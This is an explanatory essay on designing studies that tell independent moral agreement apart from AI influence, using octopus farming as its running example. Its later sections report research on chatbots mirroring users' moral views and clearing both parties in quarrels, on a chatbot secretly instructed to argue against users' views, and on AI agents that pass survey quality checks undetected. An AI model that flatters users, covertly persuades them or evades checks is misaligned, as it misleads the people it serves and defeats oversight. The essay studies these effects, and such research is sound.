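# Study designs that separate independent moral convergence from AI influence

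## How a person can come to agree with an AI's moral verdict

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, readily answer moral questions, and people who read the answers often end up agreeing with them. Most experiments on this measure persuasion, or how much contact with an AI changes people's opinions. It is harder to measure how many of those people would have reached the same opinion without the AI. The difference matters because agreement that an AI has produced cannot serve as an independent check on the AI.

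Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to farm octopuses for food. The chatbot says it is, and most people who discuss the question with it come away agreeing. People still disagree about this issue. The Spanish company Nueva Pescanova planned the world's first octopus farm, in Gran Canaria, to produce 3,000 tonnes a year, but dropped the plan in August 2026 after a long dispute over animal welfare (Pilar, 2026, *Nueva Pescanova abandona el polémico proyecto para crear la primera granja*). *California Governor Signs Octopus Farming Ban into Law* (2024) reports that California banned octopus farming in 2024, following Washington State. World Animal Protection's *New York Just Voted to Ban Industrial Octopus Farming* (2026) reports that New York's Assembly voted 129 to 13 for a similar ban.

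### Five histories behind one answer

The chatbot's verdict is its answer that octopus farming is wrong, as distinct from the reasons it gives. Suppose a participant, Marta, ticks "wrong" on the final questionnaire. Her tick counts as an endorsement, which is a person's own acceptance of a verdict as measured by what they say or do. Marta could have come to tick "wrong" in at least five ways.

Marta's agreement with the chatbot may be independent convergence, meaning that she would have ticked "wrong" even if she had seen neither its verdict nor its arguments. "Independent" here means independent of the AI, so she may well owe the view to a documentary or a friend.

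The chatbot's reasons may instead have persuaded Marta. It might mention a 2021 review of more than 300 studies that found "very strong evidence of sentience" in octopuses, according to Plant Based News' *Mexico Introduces Bill To Ban Octopus Farming*. Marta didn't know this, and she changes her mind after thinking about what life in a tank would be like for such an animal. Or she might skim the reasons and accept the verdict because she thinks such a knowledgeable AI is probably right about this too. This is deference, which means adopting a verdict because of who or what gave it, not because of the reasons.

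Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, use two everyday cases to explain the difference between trusting a speaker and being persuaded by an argument. Most people who believe a physicist about exotic phases of matter haven't verified the claims; they believe them because the physicist seems to know. But when a friend points out that a downhill mountain bike is a poor choice for a flat five-mile commute, the buyer can see why without trusting the friend's taste in bikes. Landes and colleagues stress that someone can also be swayed partly by the argument and partly by trust in whoever made it.

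People's own accounts do not always show why they came to agree with an AI. One participant in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), explaining the effect of an AI that gave reasons, said, "He put forward arguments about moral and ethical norms, I agree." Perhaps the arguments convinced this person, or perhaps it was enough that the AI gave some. Group results can be similarly unclear. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) showed people ChatGPT's counterarguments to their first judgments, and more than 30% reversed themselves in each of two dilemmas. The reversals may reflect cognitive offloading (leaving the thinking to the machine) or susceptibility to moral persuasion, a question the paper raises in its subtitle.

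Marta may also agree with the chatbot because it fitted its verdict to the opinion she already held, which is called mirroring. She mentioned early on that she gave up meat years ago. Had she introduced herself as a fish farmer, she might have received the opposite verdict and agreed with that. Models are pliable enough to make this a real worry. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the verdicts of four models held fairly steady under superficial changes of wording but shifted a good deal with the point of view of the story.

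Finally, Marta may have guessed that the researchers hoped she would come to agree with the AI, and answered accordingly. Psychologists call this a demand effect, a change in answers caused by participants guessing what the researcher wants. She would then report agreeing with the verdict without accepting it.

AI influence here means the part of people's agreement with an AI that would be absent if they had not encountered its output. This includes being convinced by the AI's reasons as well as deferring to it. It does not include mirroring, because Marta would have held her view anyway. But the chatbot's verdict depends on hers, so their agreement is not evidence about octopuses.

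### Agreement without an answer key

No one can check by observation whether octopus farming is wrong, as they could check a weather forecast by waiting a day. In *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem*, Cholbi (2007) argues that moral experts, if they exist, don't need other people's moral expertise, while those who do need it know too little to tell whether the advice they get on a complex question is correct. They therefore can't tell whether the adviser is an expert.

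*Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi 2018) describes what a person gives up by deferring to an expert. The person disclaims the ability to evaluate the evidence fully for herself, and her main ground for the judgment becomes the expert's vouching for it. Cholbi also notes that people feel the need for an expert when a case is new or their intuitions about it clash, and rarely when the question is whether to keep promises or avoid causing harm, which nearly everyone already knows about. People are therefore likely to want an AI's verdict most in the cases where they are least able to check it, and industrial farming of an animal as unlike a human being as an octopus is probably one of these.

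Some philosophers reply that moral advice can build up a track record. They argue that if people's lives keep going better once they follow an adviser, and nothing else has changed, the adviser probably knows something. That test might work for advice about a marriage, but it is little help with the octopus question, because the people taking the advice are not the ones whose lives are at stake.

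Another way to evaluate AI moral answers without an answer key is to judge whether they are reasonable. Lazar does this in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, where a reasonable answer is one that is well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. This method does not assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. It is a sensible way to grade a model, but "octopus farming is wrong" and "octopus farming is acceptable under strict welfare rules" might both pass, which doesn't help someone decide which to believe.

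Suppose thousands of people discuss a moral question with an AI, and most come to think its verdict is right. If they deferred to the AI, using their agreement to show that the verdict is correct is circular, because their main reason for accepting it is that the AI gave it. An AI can also produce agreement in more than one direction. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of 53 people, conversations with a chatbot prompted to shift their judgments made those judgments stricter in some cases and more lenient in others.

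### What each person would have answered

All of Marta's histories end in the same tick. What separates them is what she would have ticked in other circumstances, and statisticians have a notation for this, potential outcomes, whose formal use *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008) traces to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments in 1923. For any one person, let Y be 1 if she agrees that octopus farming is wrong and 0 if she does not. Her answer may depend on the condition she is in, so she has one potential answer for each:

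- Y(0), if researchers ask her at once
- Y(1), if they ask her after she has thought about the question without help
- Y(2), if they ask her after she has read the AI's reasons with no label saying where they came from
- Y(3), if they ask her after she has read the AI's verdict, labelled as the AI's, with the same reasons

The AI's influence on Marta is Y(3) − Y(1). If both are 1, the difference is zero and she would have agreed anyway. If Y(3) is 1 and Y(1) is 0, the AI caused her agreement. If Y(3) is 0 and Y(1) is 1, the AI kept her from a view she would otherwise have reached.

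No study can calculate the difference between the verdict a person gives after reading an AI's reasons and the verdict she would have given without them. She goes through one condition and gives one answer, and once she has read the reasons, she cannot go back to not having read them. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Averages are easier to get at. Let a computer pick each person's condition at random. The people who land in the AI group then differ only by chance from those who land in the reflection group: there will be about as many animal lovers in each, about as many anglers, and about as many people who would have ended up agreeing whatever happened. The reflection group's answers therefore estimate what the AI group would have said, on average, without the AI. Writing D for the condition a person gets and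 E for an average,

E[Y given D = c] = E[Y(c) given D = c] = E[Y(c)].

The first step uses only the fact that people in condition c give their condition-c answer. The second step requires randomisation, which makes D independent of the potential answers. It would fail if people chose for themselves whether to consult the AI, since those who ask a chatbot about octopuses may already be uneasy about eating them. With random assignment, the average influence is E[Y(3)] − E[Y(1)], the difference between two group percentages. *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) describes this trade-off, in which researchers give up on individual effects and recover the average ones.

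Another assumption is that one person's condition does not affect another person's answer. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) calls this no interference. Students who take part in the same week and discuss the study with each other would violate it.

### An invented example

The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works. Researchers randomly assign 1,600 people to four groups of 400 and ask everyone whether farming octopuses for food is wrong.

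| Group | Agree that it is wrong | Step from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Asked at once | 40% | |
| After unaided reflection | 48% | 8 points |
| After the AI's reasons, unlabelled | 58% | 10 points |
| After the AI's labelled verdict with the same reasons | 70% | 12 points |

Among people who see the AI's verdict, 70% agree with it. Among those who don't see it but have time to think, 48% agree, so the AI's influence is 22 points. Using people asked at once for comparison, of whom 40% agree, would give 30 points and wrongly credit the AI with 8 points that people gained by thinking. Those 8 points are movement towards the AI's verdict among people who never saw it.

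The 10-point step is how much the reasons add when people don't know their source. The 12-point step may not be deference, because people in the last group saw the verdict stated outright and also learned that it came from an AI, and either could have led them to guess what answer the researchers wanted. The sizes of the steps also depend on whether the reasons or the labelled verdict are added first. If another group had seen the labelled verdict without reasons, its agreement might have reached 66%, leaving only 4 points for the reasons to add. This is plausible because in one of the experiments by Landes and colleagues, good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons.

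The 22 points are also a net figure, because an AI can repel people as well as persuade them. A participant in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, for example, thought the technology was not yet developed enough to be trusted on such questions. If the AI repels no one, the 70 people in every hundred who agree include all 48 who would agree after reflection, plus 22 whom the AI won over. At the other extreme, the AI drives away 30 of the 48 and wins over all 52 of the others, and the total is still 70. So the number of people whose agreement depends on the AI could be anywhere from 22 to 52 in every hundred, and these percentages cannot narrow the range unless one assumes that the AI repels few people.

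Chance also affects the size of each step. With 400 people per group, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way. Chance is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap, but the 8 points from reflection could easily be 2 or 14. Halving the margin would take four times as many people.

### Good reasons and shared mistakes

None of this makes the 22 points a bad thing. If Marta changes her mind because she can see that an argument about octopus sentience is sound, the AI has influenced her much as a good book might have. Landes and colleagues argue that people who weigh an adviser's reasons for themselves develop their own moral understanding, and that the adviser's trustworthiness then matters much less because the result depends on their own judgment. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) gives the source some weight too, treating an AI's output as one reason to consider among others but not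 as a replacement for a person's judgment. Agreement reached in this way may be legitimate, but the person's opinion was not formed independently of the AI's.

A person can feel convinced without having been given good reasons. Lazar is wary of human raters' preferences between answers because length and style often influence those preferences. An argument can also mislead by omission. *The Tangled Tentacles of Octopus Farming* opposes octopus farming but reports its supporters' claim that it would relieve pressure on wild octopus fisheries. A chatbot that left out this claim could persuade people to oppose octopus farming using only true statements.

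People and an AI can reach the same verdict independently and still make the same mistake. Suppose the question of whether octopus farming is wrong has a right answer, both answers start out equally likely, and the AI gets such questions right six times in ten. The AI's verdict that octopus farming is wrong then makes the odds 6 to 4, or 1.5 to 1, in favor of that answer. If people thinking alone are equally reliable, reach the same verdict, and make errors unrelated to the AI's, the odds rise to (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.4), or 2.25 to 1, which is still far from proof. If the errors have the same source, the second opinion may add nothing, leaving the odds at 1.5 to 1.

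A person and an AI may well agree because their views come from a common source. Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that the moral output of present systems reflects the principles of the people who made them, through the text the systems learn from and the human raters who score their answers. A participant may have read an article against octopus farming that was also in the model's training data. A model trained only on European writing from 1700 would probably have agreed with most readers of that writing that the slave trade was acceptable, without either having persuaded the other.

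## Control groups that have not met the AI's verdict

The 22 points of AI influence in the octopus example came from comparing people who saw the AI's verdict with people who had thought about the question alone. A different comparison group would have given a different number. Suppose the researchers add two more groups of 400. The first group chats with the same AI about gardening, and 41% of them then say that octopus farming is wrong. The second group hears the AI's verdict and reasons, word for word, from a human being who presents them as her own, and 63% say it is wrong.

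| Comparison group | Agree | Gap to the AI group's 70% | What the gap still contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact, asked at once | 40% | 30 points | Time to think, dealing with a chatbot, the AI's case |
| Neutral conversation with the AI | 41% | 29 points | Time to think, the AI's case |
| Unaided reflection | 48% | 22 points | Dealing with a chatbot, the AI's case |
| A person giving the same argument | 63% | 7 points | Whatever it adds that the source is an AI |

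Comparing against the no-contact group accounts only for what people think before any intervention. The gardening chat, a neutral-conversation control, also accounts for the effects of spending ten minutes with a chatbot, such as boredom or a good mood. It loses the same sort of people as the treatment group when the chat window won't load. In the example, this adjustment is only 1 point. Persuasion researchers like this control. DeliberationBench, for instance, used travel as the neutral subject.

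A reflection control group has to think about octopuses for as long as the AI group does. Researchers can ask its members to write down considerations on both sides but should not suggest any, since a prompt like "consider whether an octopus can suffer" already supplies half of the AI's argument. This design misses people who would have reached the verdict independently after reading more evidence. Someone might have found a review of 300 studies of sentience in a library next week, but she can't work out its findings by reflecting for ten minutes. Where the facts favour the verdict, 48% is therefore probably a low estimate of how many people would eventually reach it unaided.

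Comparing the AI group with the human speaker's group controls for the effect of the argument. The speaker's group can't replace the reflection group, because its members have heard everything the AI had to say. If 70% of them had agreed as well, the AI would have had no special power over people, but the extra 22 points over the reflection group would still have come from hearing the argument.

### What a neutral conversation leaves in

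Take the reflection group away and look at what remains: 41% agree after the gardening chat and 70% after the AI's verdict. Let Y(n) be a person's answer after a neutral conversation. As before, Y(1) is her answer after thinking alone and Y(3) her answer after the labelled verdict with its reasons. Then

E[Y(3)] − E[Y(n)] = (E[Y(3)] − E[Y(1)]) + (E[Y(1)] − E[Y(n)]).

The left side is the 29 points that the study measures. On the right, the first term is the AI's influence and the second is the effect of thinking, and the study cannot divide the 29 points between them. The AI accounts for 27 points if thinking alone would have brought 43% of people to agree, but for 2 points if it would have brought 68% to agree. A bigger sample doesn't help, because the data would look the same in both cases.

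*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a large experiment from November 2026. Some participants had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The control group talked with a chatbot about their impressions of autumn. The open argument moved attitudes 0.36 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread), which the researchers convert to 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote.

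The people chatting about autumn were not thinking about basic income, so some of the 21 points may come from being given a reason to think about it. Perhaps only a few do, because the chatbot argued against what each person already believed, and most people would probably not have changed their minds on their own. This is a guess that the experiment can't test, because it had no group that reflected on basic income without the chatbot.

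This is not a flaw in a study of persuasion. If a company uses a chatbot to persuade voters, the thinking the chatbot provokes is part of the company's influence, so comparison with a neutral conversation gives the right total effect. But it would be wrong to quote the 21 points as the share of people who would never have reached that view on their own.

### When the control group has met the AI's case

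Even participants in a reflection group may encounter the AI's argument. One might ask ChatGPT during the study whether octopus farming is wrong, or might have asked it a month earlier. Or her brother might have asked it and repeated the argument to her, and she may not know that it came from an AI.

Suppose 20% of the reflection group have in effect met the AI's case, and that they agree at the AI group's rate of 70%. The group as a whole then shows

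0.8 × 48% + 0.2 × 70% = 52.4%.

A researcher who doesn't know that 20% of the control group has met the AI's case will overestimate independent convergence by 4.4 points and report an AI influence of 17.6 points instead of 22. More generally, if a share c of the control group has met the AI's case, the measured influence is (1 − c) times the true influence.

| Share of the control group that has met the AI's case | Agreement in the control group | Measured AI influence |
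|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.0% | 22.0 points |
| 1% | 48.2% | 21.8 points |
| 8% | 49.8% | 20.2 points |
| 20% | 52.4% | 17.6 points |
| 84% | 66.5% | 3.5 points |

A researcher who knew c could correct the estimate by dividing 17.6 by 0.8. In practice nobody knows c well, and the exposed people may not answer as the AI group does. If they met only the AI's reasons, without a label, 58% of them might agree, which would bring agreement in the control group to 50%. They might also have asked a different model whose answers defend octopus farming. If only 30% of them then agree, agreement in the control group drops to 44.4%, and the study overestimates the AI's influence, at 25.6 points, instead of underestimating it.

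Automated respondents distort the results in another way. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a browser and fill in the survey by itself, has no opinion to influence. If 20% of every group are agents that always tick "wrong", that answer makes up 58.4% of responses in the reflection group and 76% in the AI group. The difference is again 17.6 points, but the study now overstates independent convergence by more than 10 points.

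### How many participants get help from AI

Much of this research is done on recruitment platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people answer surveys for money. Estimates of AI use there range from under 1% to over 80%, largely because researchers counted different things.

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, distinguish three kinds of LLM pollution. Participants may get some help from a language model, hand over the whole study to one, or behave differently because they expect AI to be present or have been influenced by earlier contact with it, which the paper calls spillover. In the team's pilot on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some answers showed signs of AI use, with phrases such as "I don't experience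 confusion in the same way humans do". In the main study, which blocked pasting and added other safeguards, 4.7% tried to copy or paste.

Copying alone is weak evidence of AI use, since people also copy a word to look it up. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found at least one copy or paste in 30.7% of responses to their surveys about drones and privacy, so they also applied a stricter test. It flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in outside text of at least ten words, people who pasted once for every open question, and people who admitted using AI. The test flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. The groups are small, the answers date from July and August 2025, and the researchers could not confirm that any flagged answer came from a model. Two fifths of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may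 point to an organised operation. The Prolific figure, at least, is similar to another from the same summer. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 participants and put AI help or other outsourcing at about 9%.

The lowest figures come from a search for AI agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Prolific funded, covers 5,200 respondents in 13 conditions on 10 platforms. Its automated check flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or fewer everywhere else. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports the same result as under 1% at 12 of 13 companies. These figures are compatible with Xu and Malkin's 8%, because a person who pastes a question into ChatGPT and pastes back the reply passes a test for agents. The Prolific-funded team also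 found signs of such AI help, mostly on open-ended or difficult questions, and treated it separately.

Estimates of AI use also depend on whether one counts people or submissions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (Guntuku, 2026) matched ChatGPT histories donated by survey workers who used it weekly with records of their 712,930 submissions. Of these workers, 68% had used AI on a study at least once, but AI help appeared in only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases. The 1% figure is more relevant to a control group, which is a collection of submissions, though a puzzling moral question might well tempt more people to use AI than the average survey does.

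Guntuku's histories also show that half of the assisted submissions involved questions with a limited set of answers, which the platform's detector for open-ended text doesn't cover. The octopus question is of this kind. A participant can read a chatbot's opinion, go back to the survey and tick "wrong" without typing, so keystrokes don't reveal the chatbot's use.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used five tests to detect AI responses on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The team also asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. When the team dropped the flagged responses, MTurk's average fell to 1.22, and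 its remaining difference from the in-person average was small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI responses inflated the rating. But people who use AI on surveys may sincerely think it is fine, in which case the flagged answers were real moral opinions and dropping them made the sample less representative. Researchers who remove flagged responses from a control group face the same uncertainty.

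### Westwood's warning and its critics

Much of the recent alarm goes back to a paper by the political scientist Westwood, *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). Westwood built an AI agent that passed the usual quality checks, and argued that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. He thought AI fraud was probably already happening but admitted that no one had precisely measured its extent. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues extended the warning to reaction-time experiments in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (2026), because some of their 39 Prolific participants had responded in ways that looked simulated. They later conceded, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, that the patterns were not enough to establish that bots were present.

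Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood treats three things as one: people who get help with an answer, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate undetected on a platform for months. They say he demonstrated the second but drew conclusions about the third. They also complain that he withheld his code. Leib Litman, in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, likens the difference to that between taking money from a piggy bank and from a bank vault.

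Several of the critics have a stake in the answer. Litman cofounded CloudResearch, a recruitment company, and a Prolific employee and a former Prolific adviser helped write the reply, which the journal *PNAS* rejected. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside Prolific can verify the study it funded, because the company hasn't released its detection tool. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led that study, answers that the flagged responses were too poor to come from modern AI. They were inconsistent and showed little comprehension, whereas the chatbots his team tried on the same survey beat humans on nearly every measure. He suspects the responses came from older, scripted bots.

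The audit by Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities, mostly supports the critics about the present. Prolific's 6% rate was statistically indistinguishable from the 2.4% rate among verified humans. The audit also supports Westwood about what is possible, since an agent whose designer knew all the tests was never detected, though it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. For a reflection control, the bigger worry is a participant who quietly asks a chatbot what to think, which the dispute over agents hardly addresses.

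### Eight weeks with a chatbot that has an opinion

Contact with AI outside the study is harder to rule out. Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, found that 52% of American adults were already using language models by March 2025. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* raises the question of when researchers should treat AI help as part of how people now think. That may be reasonable for measuring public opinion, but it isn't for testing independent convergence, however normal such help becomes.

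Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may not have encountered its case against octopus farming. The main part of the experiment by Velez and colleagues gives some idea of how much ordinary use can change people's views. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot that the team had built. After four weeks, a computer randomly assigned some participants to spend eight weeks with a version that had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the unmodified version, and the team drew the participants for the open argument at the end from this group.

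Eight weeks of this stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval roughly 0 to 0.069), or about 1 percentage point on the yes-or-no vote. The effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The team then gave everyone an economics news story and suggested economic topics for discussion, and the share rose to 60%.

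Low exposure explains only part of the stealth chatbot's smaller effect. Assignment to the stealth version raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.068 standard deviations among those it reached, less than a fifth of the 0.36 from one open conversation. The stealth chatbot's remarks on basic income were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open argument.

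If these proportions held for octopus farming, background exposure would bias a control group only slightly. The stealth effect was about a tenth the size of the open one, so even if everyone in the reflection group had used such a chatbot for eight weeks, their 48% would rise by only about 2 points. Moral topics may come up even less often than economic ones. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

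There are good reasons not to rely on this experiment too heavily. Velez and colleagues studied support for one policy, which they chose because few people have firm opinions about it, and a policy preference is not a moral verdict. Their chatbot inserted its arguments into conversations about something else. Someone troubled by a moral question is more likely to ask the chatbot about it directly, which is closer to the open conversation. Eight weeks is also short compared with years of use, and the experiment did not track arguments that reach people through friends and relatives. Other features probably made the stealth effect larger than it would be in real life. For example, the participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week.

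### Keeping AI out of the control group

The surest way to stop participants from consulting a chatbot is to watch them. In the published version of *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) consider live video sessions with spoken answers the most secure option, but warn that they take a lot of staff time. People who answer a moral question aloud to a researcher may also say what sounds decent. Typing answers on a locked-down computer in a supervised room would avoid this. Supervision covers only the session, so researchers would still need to ask afterwards whether participants had ever discussed the question with an AI. They would still miss AI arguments that reached participants through other people, such as a brother over dinner.

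Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and may help. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they had asked, compared with 4 of 50 in the ordinary version. That difference could easily be chance, and zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. In an earlier experiment that Rilla and colleagues cite, up to 24% of people used AI despite being asked not to.

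Researchers can use keystroke records to detect pasted text, which is useful if participants must explain their answer in writing. If participants only tick a box, the best available clue is that they left the survey page. When Xu and Malkin tried using frequent tab switches as a sign of AI use, this measure matched their main test about 80% of the time, but it missed many of the people whom that test had flagged and produced many false alarms. Researchers have to apply any exclusion rule to every group, because removing suspected AI users from the control group alone undoes the random assignment.

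Answers collected before chatbots existed can't have been influenced by them. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes how the sociologist Janet Xu and two colleagues used three studies from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to see how human answers differ from AI-written ones. A moral survey from before that date could also serve as a comparison group. But people who were asked about octopus farming in 2021 had not heard of California's ban, so if more people object today, news of the ban may be the reason rather than AI. Researchers also can't go back and ask those respondents to think for ten minutes before answering.

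Another possible control group is people who rarely use AI, but they differ from everyone else in other ways too. According to Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public*, Americans who have used language models tend to be younger, richer and better educated, and are more often men. A control group of non-users would therefore be older and poorer and include more women, and might well think differently about animals regardless of any chatbot's influence. Statistical weighting can correct for age and income, but not for unmeasured traits, such as a general dislike of new technology that leads someone to avoid chatbots and oppose octopus farms. In the Association for Psychological Science's article, Westwood suggests going back to student samples and to people recruited by home address. This would get researchers away from professional survey-takers,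 but students are young and educated, so they are a poor source of people who haven't used AI.

Random assignment would deal with these differences. Researchers could take regular chatbot users, pay a random half of them to give up chatbots for two months, check their usage logs, and then ask everybody about octopus farming. The abstainers would still remember what they had read before and hear AI arguments from friends, so the comparison would measure only the effect of recent use. A simple comparison of final answers would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.034 standard deviations. Also asking everyone the question before the two months begin would reduce that number.

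## Measuring earlier views and checking whether the AI mirrors them

Asking people about octopus farming before they see any of the AI's output gives researchers a baseline answer for each person. Studies with a baseline need fewer participants, because researchers can compare people who gave the same first answer. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, the trial of giving up chatbots would need about 4,900 people per group instead of 13,600.

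Baselines also help with a problem from the octopus example, where the number of people whose agreement depended on the AI could be anywhere from 22 to 52 in every hundred. Suppose, for the moment, that being asked first has no effect on anyone's later answer, and that the final answers break down like this:

| First answer | People per hundred | Say "wrong" after the AI's verdict | Say "wrong" after reflection |
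|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 40 | 37 | 37 |
| "Not wrong" | 60 | 33 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 48 |

Of the 40 people who first answered "wrong", only 3 would have dropped that view after reflection, so at most 3 kept it because of the AI. Of the other 60, the AI persuaded between 22 and 33. The combined range is now 22 to 36, which is much narrower.

A baseline can't show whether the chatbot adjusted its verdict to match Marta's. If it tells 90% of participants what they already think, 90% will agree with it without anyone having changed their mind. The study therefore also needs a record of the verdict the AI gives before it knows anything about the participant. The simplest method is to collect the AI's verdict and reasons in advance and show every participant the same stored text. In a live conversation, Marta's first message may reveal her view, so researchers have to instruct the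 chatbot to keep to the stored verdict or measure how far its answers depart from it.

### A mirroring test

To find out how far it bends, researchers put the same question to the AI many times while pretending to be different people.

1. Fix the wording, the model version and the settings, and decide in advance what counts as "wrong", "not wrong" and "no verdict".
2. Open a new session with memory switched off, ask the question without stating a view, and record the verdict. Do this 100 times.
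3. Open 100 new sessions with "I think octopus farming is wrong" before the question, and another 100 with "I think octopus farming is fine".
4. Subtract the share of "wrong" verdicts given to supporters from the share given to opponents.
5. Repeat the test with milder opinions, and with hints such as "I gave up meat years ago" or "I run a fish farm".

Suppose the chatbot answers "wrong" in 80 of 100 sessions where the user states no view, 92 of 100 with an opponent and 50 of 100 with a supporter. The gap between opponents and supporters is 42 points, and 30 of those come from the chatbot answering "wrong" less often to supporters than to users who state no view. Each condition needs many sessions, because a chatbot that answers "wrong" 80% of the time to everybody will still give different answers in 32% of pairs of sessions. One conversation with each side therefore proves very little.

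Step 5 includes milder opinions because a test that used only extreme ones could miss the mirroring that ordinary participants would get. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested eight models on moral dilemmas and found that they accommodated views near their own but not those beyond a certain distance, which varied by model. The "no verdict" category matters because, in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models that partly agreed with an opinion when they evaluated it independently often endorsed it fully, or took no stance, when replying to the person who held it.

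Models don't always side with the user. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that adding a line of self-justification, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", often made a model more likely to blame the narrator.

### How often models side with both parties

Another version of the test gives a model the same quarrel from each party's side, in separate conversations. Myra Cheng and colleagues included it in ELEPHANT, a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter or agree with its user. The quarrels come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A model counts as morally sycophantic if it clears both parties of wrongdoing. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* reports that Cheng's team found models affirmed both sides in nearly half of cases.

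Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this test on four newer models in May 2026, using 1,000 pairs of stories. They accessed each model through both the API (the channel software developers use) and the consumer website.

| Model | Cleared both parties, API | Cleared both parties, consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
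| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the models took both sides about twice as often on the website as through the API, and DeepSeek did the reverse. A researcher who checks for mirroring through the API and then sends participants to the website has therefore not tested what the participants will use. The version matters as well. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 5 May, during data collection, and Klem and Peters had to set their software to select the old one. Successive training stages of the same model can also differ. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how often SmolLM3, a small model, validated people whom Reddit had judged at fault. The rate was 62% after the model had trained on example conversations and 52% after a later stage of preference training.

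Klem and Peters argue that a model can clear both parties to a quarrel only by making inconsistent moral judgments. That is probably true in many cases, but their own example is less clear. A 15-year-old is angry that her mother went for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner, and the mother describes "a much-needed night with my coworkers". The two accounts differ slightly, and one could also think that the mother was entitled to go out and the teenager was entitled to be annoyed. The models had to pick one of two labels and couldn't answer that nobody was at fault. The percentages are therefore better read as upper limits on mirroring in quarrels of this kind. They don't carry over directly to octopus farming, where users usually ask about a practice rather than their own conduct.

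### When there is no single verdict to agree with

The mirroring test assumes that the AI has a verdict of its own when the user states no view, but the AI may not have one. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They started a new conversation each time and varied the wording slightly but not the substance. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

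Later work has found patterns in this sort of inconsistency. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with human participants. As *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, favouring inaction over action. They also had a yes–no bias, tending to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model tends to answer "no" whether it is asked if you should leave the call to help or if you should stay on it.

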